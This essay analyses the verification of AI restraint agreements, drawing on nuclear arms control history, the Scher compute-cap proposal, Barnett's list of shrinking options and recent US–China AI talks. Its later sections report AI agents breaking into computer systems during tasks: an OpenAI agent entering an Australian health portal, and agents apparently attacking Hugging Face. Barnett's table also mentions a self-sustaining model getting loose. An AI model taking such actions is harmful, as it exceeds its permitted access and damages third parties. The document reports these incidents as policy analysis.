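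Some invented numbers show how two countries that both want a limit can fail to agree on one. Suppose that one country demands 60 points of assurance and gets 10 from each inspection, so it needs six inspections a year. The other can afford to expose 40 points' worth of secrets and loses 8 at each inspection, so it will allow five at most. But if the inspectors learned less about unrelated matters, so that each visit exposed only 6 points, the second country could allow six visits and the two could agree. In general, they can agree only if

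A / a ≤ E / e

where A is the assurance one country demands, a is the assurance it gets from each inspection, E is the exposure the other can afford, and e is the exposure from each inspection.

Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the problem is worst when outsiders can't see enough from a distance and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen together. Vaynman and Volpe's concepts of distinguishability and integration describe which technologies have this problem.

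### The test ban talks and the Baruch Plan

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

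To see how much the difference mattered, suppose that there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15% chance of finding the test with three inspections a year and a 35% chance with seven. Over five years of such cheating, their chance of catching at least one test would be about 56% with three inspections a year and 88% with seven. Scientists can estimate these chances, but they can't say whether 56% is enough.

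The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the comprehensive ban failed. That August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which countries could detect without inspectors, but both kept testing underground.

Bernard Baruch presented an earlier and far more ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946 on behalf of the United States, which then had the world's only atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would control the raw materials, have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity, and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

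*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe cite growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps supports this explanation, since the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors, who could have learned where its important factories were, while the United States still had bombs it could use against them.

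Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained by keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

A cap on AI training could look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union, because it would leave American companies with the best models and most of the chips. But a cap would also stop the gap from growing, and a Chinese government that expected to lose the race might prefer a permanent small disadvantage to a large one.

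### Warning, limits and bans

Rivals can agree on much less than Baruch wanted. The table sets out three degrees of agreement.

| Degree | What each country promises | What its rival has to check | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | To report serious accidents or announce large training runs | That it has left nothing important out | Surprise and some secrecy |
| Limit | To keep an activity below a stated level | That it has not crossed the level | Whatever lies above the level |
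| Ban | Not to build or use a type of system at all | That nobody in the country is doing so | The whole system, including its benefits |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, while the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. Whether a restriction is a limit or a ban can depend on how broadly someone describes the activity. A cap on training computation limits AI development as a whole, but it bans every model that would need more computation than the cap allows.

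An agreement to warn each other requires the least of governments, because they can go on developing AI. In the earlier example, two rivals that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% would have no reason to stop, but both could still gain from hearing about an accident before mistaking it for an attack. Daley thinks warning is most plausible when neither country is confident that a lead will last. A country that expects its lead to become decisive would lose part of its advantage by announcing what it was doing. Aschenbrenner's prediction of complete dominance is therefore an obstacle even to this weakest kind of agreement.

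### What a monitor could observe

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI to monitor, because satellites can see the data centres and power lines they need. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The few factories that make the most advanced chips also depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Monitors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder, especially smuggled ones, which leave no proper records.

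Algorithms are nearly impossible for outsiders to detect, because an idea for training a model more efficiently may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a few pages of code. Copied models are almost as difficult to find, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and a cluster that small does not stand out from other computers.

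Seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. According to Daley, the answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

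Engineers are trying to develop ways to prove compliance without exposing these secrets. A chip could, for example, produce a cryptographic record proving that it took no part in a forbidden run without revealing what it did instead. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole treaty or against a determined government. Barnett says chip monitoring still has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

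### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement to stop the training of more powerful AI. Barnett uses the proposal as his model of how governments could restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt.

Under the agreement, countries would prohibit any training run that used more than a stated amount of computation. Existing models could stay in use.

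Registering chips would make the threshold enforceable. Governments would find every cluster of AI chips above a certain size and move the chips into data centres that monitors could watch. They would also track chip production closely so that new chips went only to those data centres.

At the monitored sites, devices in or around the chips would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training and guard against tampering. Ideally, the devices would distinguish training a model from running one without revealing much else. They would allow training runs that were small or had narrow, safe purposes. If governments did not trust the devices, they could demand to see every job the chips ran. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival country confirm it, but then nobody could use those chips to run existing models either.

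The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes the threshold easier to get around, because better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then after two years at the slow rate, about 11,000 chips could train it in the same time. At the fast rate, 28 could. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a rate close to the slow end of this range.

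Barnett suggests that officials could enforce the research limits by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

Finally, each country would apply these rules at home and let others verify that it had. Barnett thinks the United States and China could agree first and then bring in their allies.

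### Costs and objections

Like any cap on training, the agreement would sacrifice the benefits of future models and cost investors money. Companies would also have to open their most valuable facilities to monitors, and some would have to move their chips.

Limits on research would restrict people who have never used a large computing cluster. A government would have to decide which papers on mathematics or chip design made AI more capable in general, and then stop scientists from writing them. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as constitutionally protected speech, so Congress might not have the power to impose such limits. Supporters could confine the agreement to large training runs, but better algorithms would then gradually make it ineffective.

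Military sites are probably the hardest political problem. Both governments may keep AI chips in places they will not show to foreigners, and each would have to convince the other that nothing forbidden was happening there. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That precedent is helpful, but START inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which have no civilian use, while AI inspectors might have to look inside machines that also run commercial services.

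A government determined to cheat could try to hide chips or disguise what it was doing. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases other countries might have to stop a violator by force. The agreement would then carry some of the same danger of war as the race it was meant to prevent, although a government attacking under a treaty would at least have warned its rival what it would not tolerate.

The proposal also assumes that people can safely keep running today's models. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor, and developers already use their models for this research. If current models ever met his definition, monitors would have to watch how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would mean inspecting even the small clusters that the agreement could otherwise ignore.

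Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power applies here too, because enforcing this agreement would give two governments detailed knowledge of, and some control over, most of the world's advanced computing. Barnett replies that governments also need much of this monitoring for milder policies, such as slowing development or requiring particular safety methods. This is true of any policy that depends on knowing who is training what, but liability laws and California's disclosure rules require far less monitoring.

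### Whether the option to restrain AI is shrinking

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and sorts them by how easily anyone could undo them.

| Class | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Countries refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules; AI companies gain political influence; someone defeats the chip monitors |
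| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips spread; more countries make advanced chips; training works across many small sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics becomes more divided or hostile |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; a far more efficient approach to AI appears; someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can survive without human help gets loose |

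Most of the reversible developments are political. For example, a new president can admit inspectors whom a predecessor refused. The nearly irreversible developments involve knowledge or software, such as a better algorithm that researchers around the world have already learned, so a government that waits for the right political moment may act too late.

Barnett adds that nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a developer trains a model, what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early. His argument for preserving the ability to stop resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving a wilderness.

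He recommends measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would locate existing stockpiles of chips and require new chips to report their location. Small buyers would rent computing power remotely instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware at a few large sites. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities and any serious incidents.

These measures are easier to defend than the agreement itself, because even someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary can see the value of being able to order one. But one of Barnett's recommendations may work against another. He wants to keep chip production concentrated, partly by restricting sales of manufacturing equipment, and he also wants the United States and China to build trust. Export controls have already angered China and encouraged its own chip industry, which makes production less concentrated. KJZZ's *Trump touts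 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that President Trump made a similar point about chips on 20 November: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, a restriction that would make their chips easier to count.

Political willingness may also grow while technical control gets harder. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive checks today but might if they came to believe the alternative was catastrophe. If another incident like the attack on Hugging Face frightened them enough, an agreement could be more likely in 2028 than in 2026, even though it would be harder to enforce. His list is not enough to tell whether leaders' fear will grow faster than algorithms improve.

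### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring technology can make a treaty harder. He considers an agreement to give warning, under which the United States and China would announce and monitor training runs above a threshold but not cap them.

Software that helps a monitor detect an undeclared run can also extract secrets from the same records. The timing of jobs might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping data. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so a country has to consider what its rival may eventually learn.

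In the earlier example, two countries could agree on six inspections a year when each inspection gave 10 points of assurance and exposed 6 points of secrets. If better analysis raises assurance to 12 points and exposure to 10, the monitoring country needs only five inspections, but the other can allow only four, so they cannot agree. If exposure had risen only to 8, they could still have agreed on five. Better analysis makes agreement harder only when it increases exposure faster than assurance.

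Daley expects politics to make the problem worse. A country worried about spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Inspectors can meet that standard only with more access, which makes the first country more worried about spying.

The test ban debate was similar. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be fairly easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as unacceptable. Supporters replied that such a test would be hard to carry out and that a cheater risked getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much certainty a treaty needed.

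Daley does not think anyone can break this cycle completely, but he suggests ways to slow it. A monitoring system should be able to prove compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. A panel that both countries trust could test proposed ways of cheating, so that opponents could not defeat an agreement just by imagining new ways to cheat. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing. Monitors would also have to detect a training run while it was under way, because a warning would come too late once a developer had trained and copied the model.

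His argument is a good reason to measure how much monitoring reveals to a rival, but he may overstate how much a treaty would add. American and Chinese intelligence agencies already use satellites, intercepted messages and AI to study each other's laboratories. A treaty would add only what they could not have learned otherwise. If that is little, better monitoring should mostly help.

### What the United States and China have agreed

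The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI for several years without agreeing to restrict its development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

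Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel to communicate about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the same two measures in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but kept the term "artificial intelligence". Both governments expected the next round of the dialogue in November.

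The channel is a narrow agreement to give warning that covers accidents but not training runs. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the governments did not say which incidents would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health data.

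Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. California requires the largest developers to do this, but they report to the state government, and the White House accord that the companies signed in September is voluntary. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during those days.

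In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go further, with the countries exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be difficult. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and much trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

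Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports from that week describe the leaders' meeting but no separate round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

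If the understanding holds, it would be a broader limit on how armies use AI than the 2024 agreement. But Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and at another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large attack. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government included the understanding in a written statement. Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

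Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Outsiders would struggle to check compliance in any case. Both armies might still have their own reasons to keep humans in charge, since a commander gains little from software that could start a war by mistake. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless clear rules specify which decisions humans must make.

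Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change from September, when he had refused to slow AI development, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ. Four days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

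Neither government has publicly proposed a joint cap on training, let alone a ban. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

The 1963 treaty suggests that the two countries could start with a modest agreement on what they can already check from outside. Barnett proposes that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Each could then check the other's list against its own satellite pictures.
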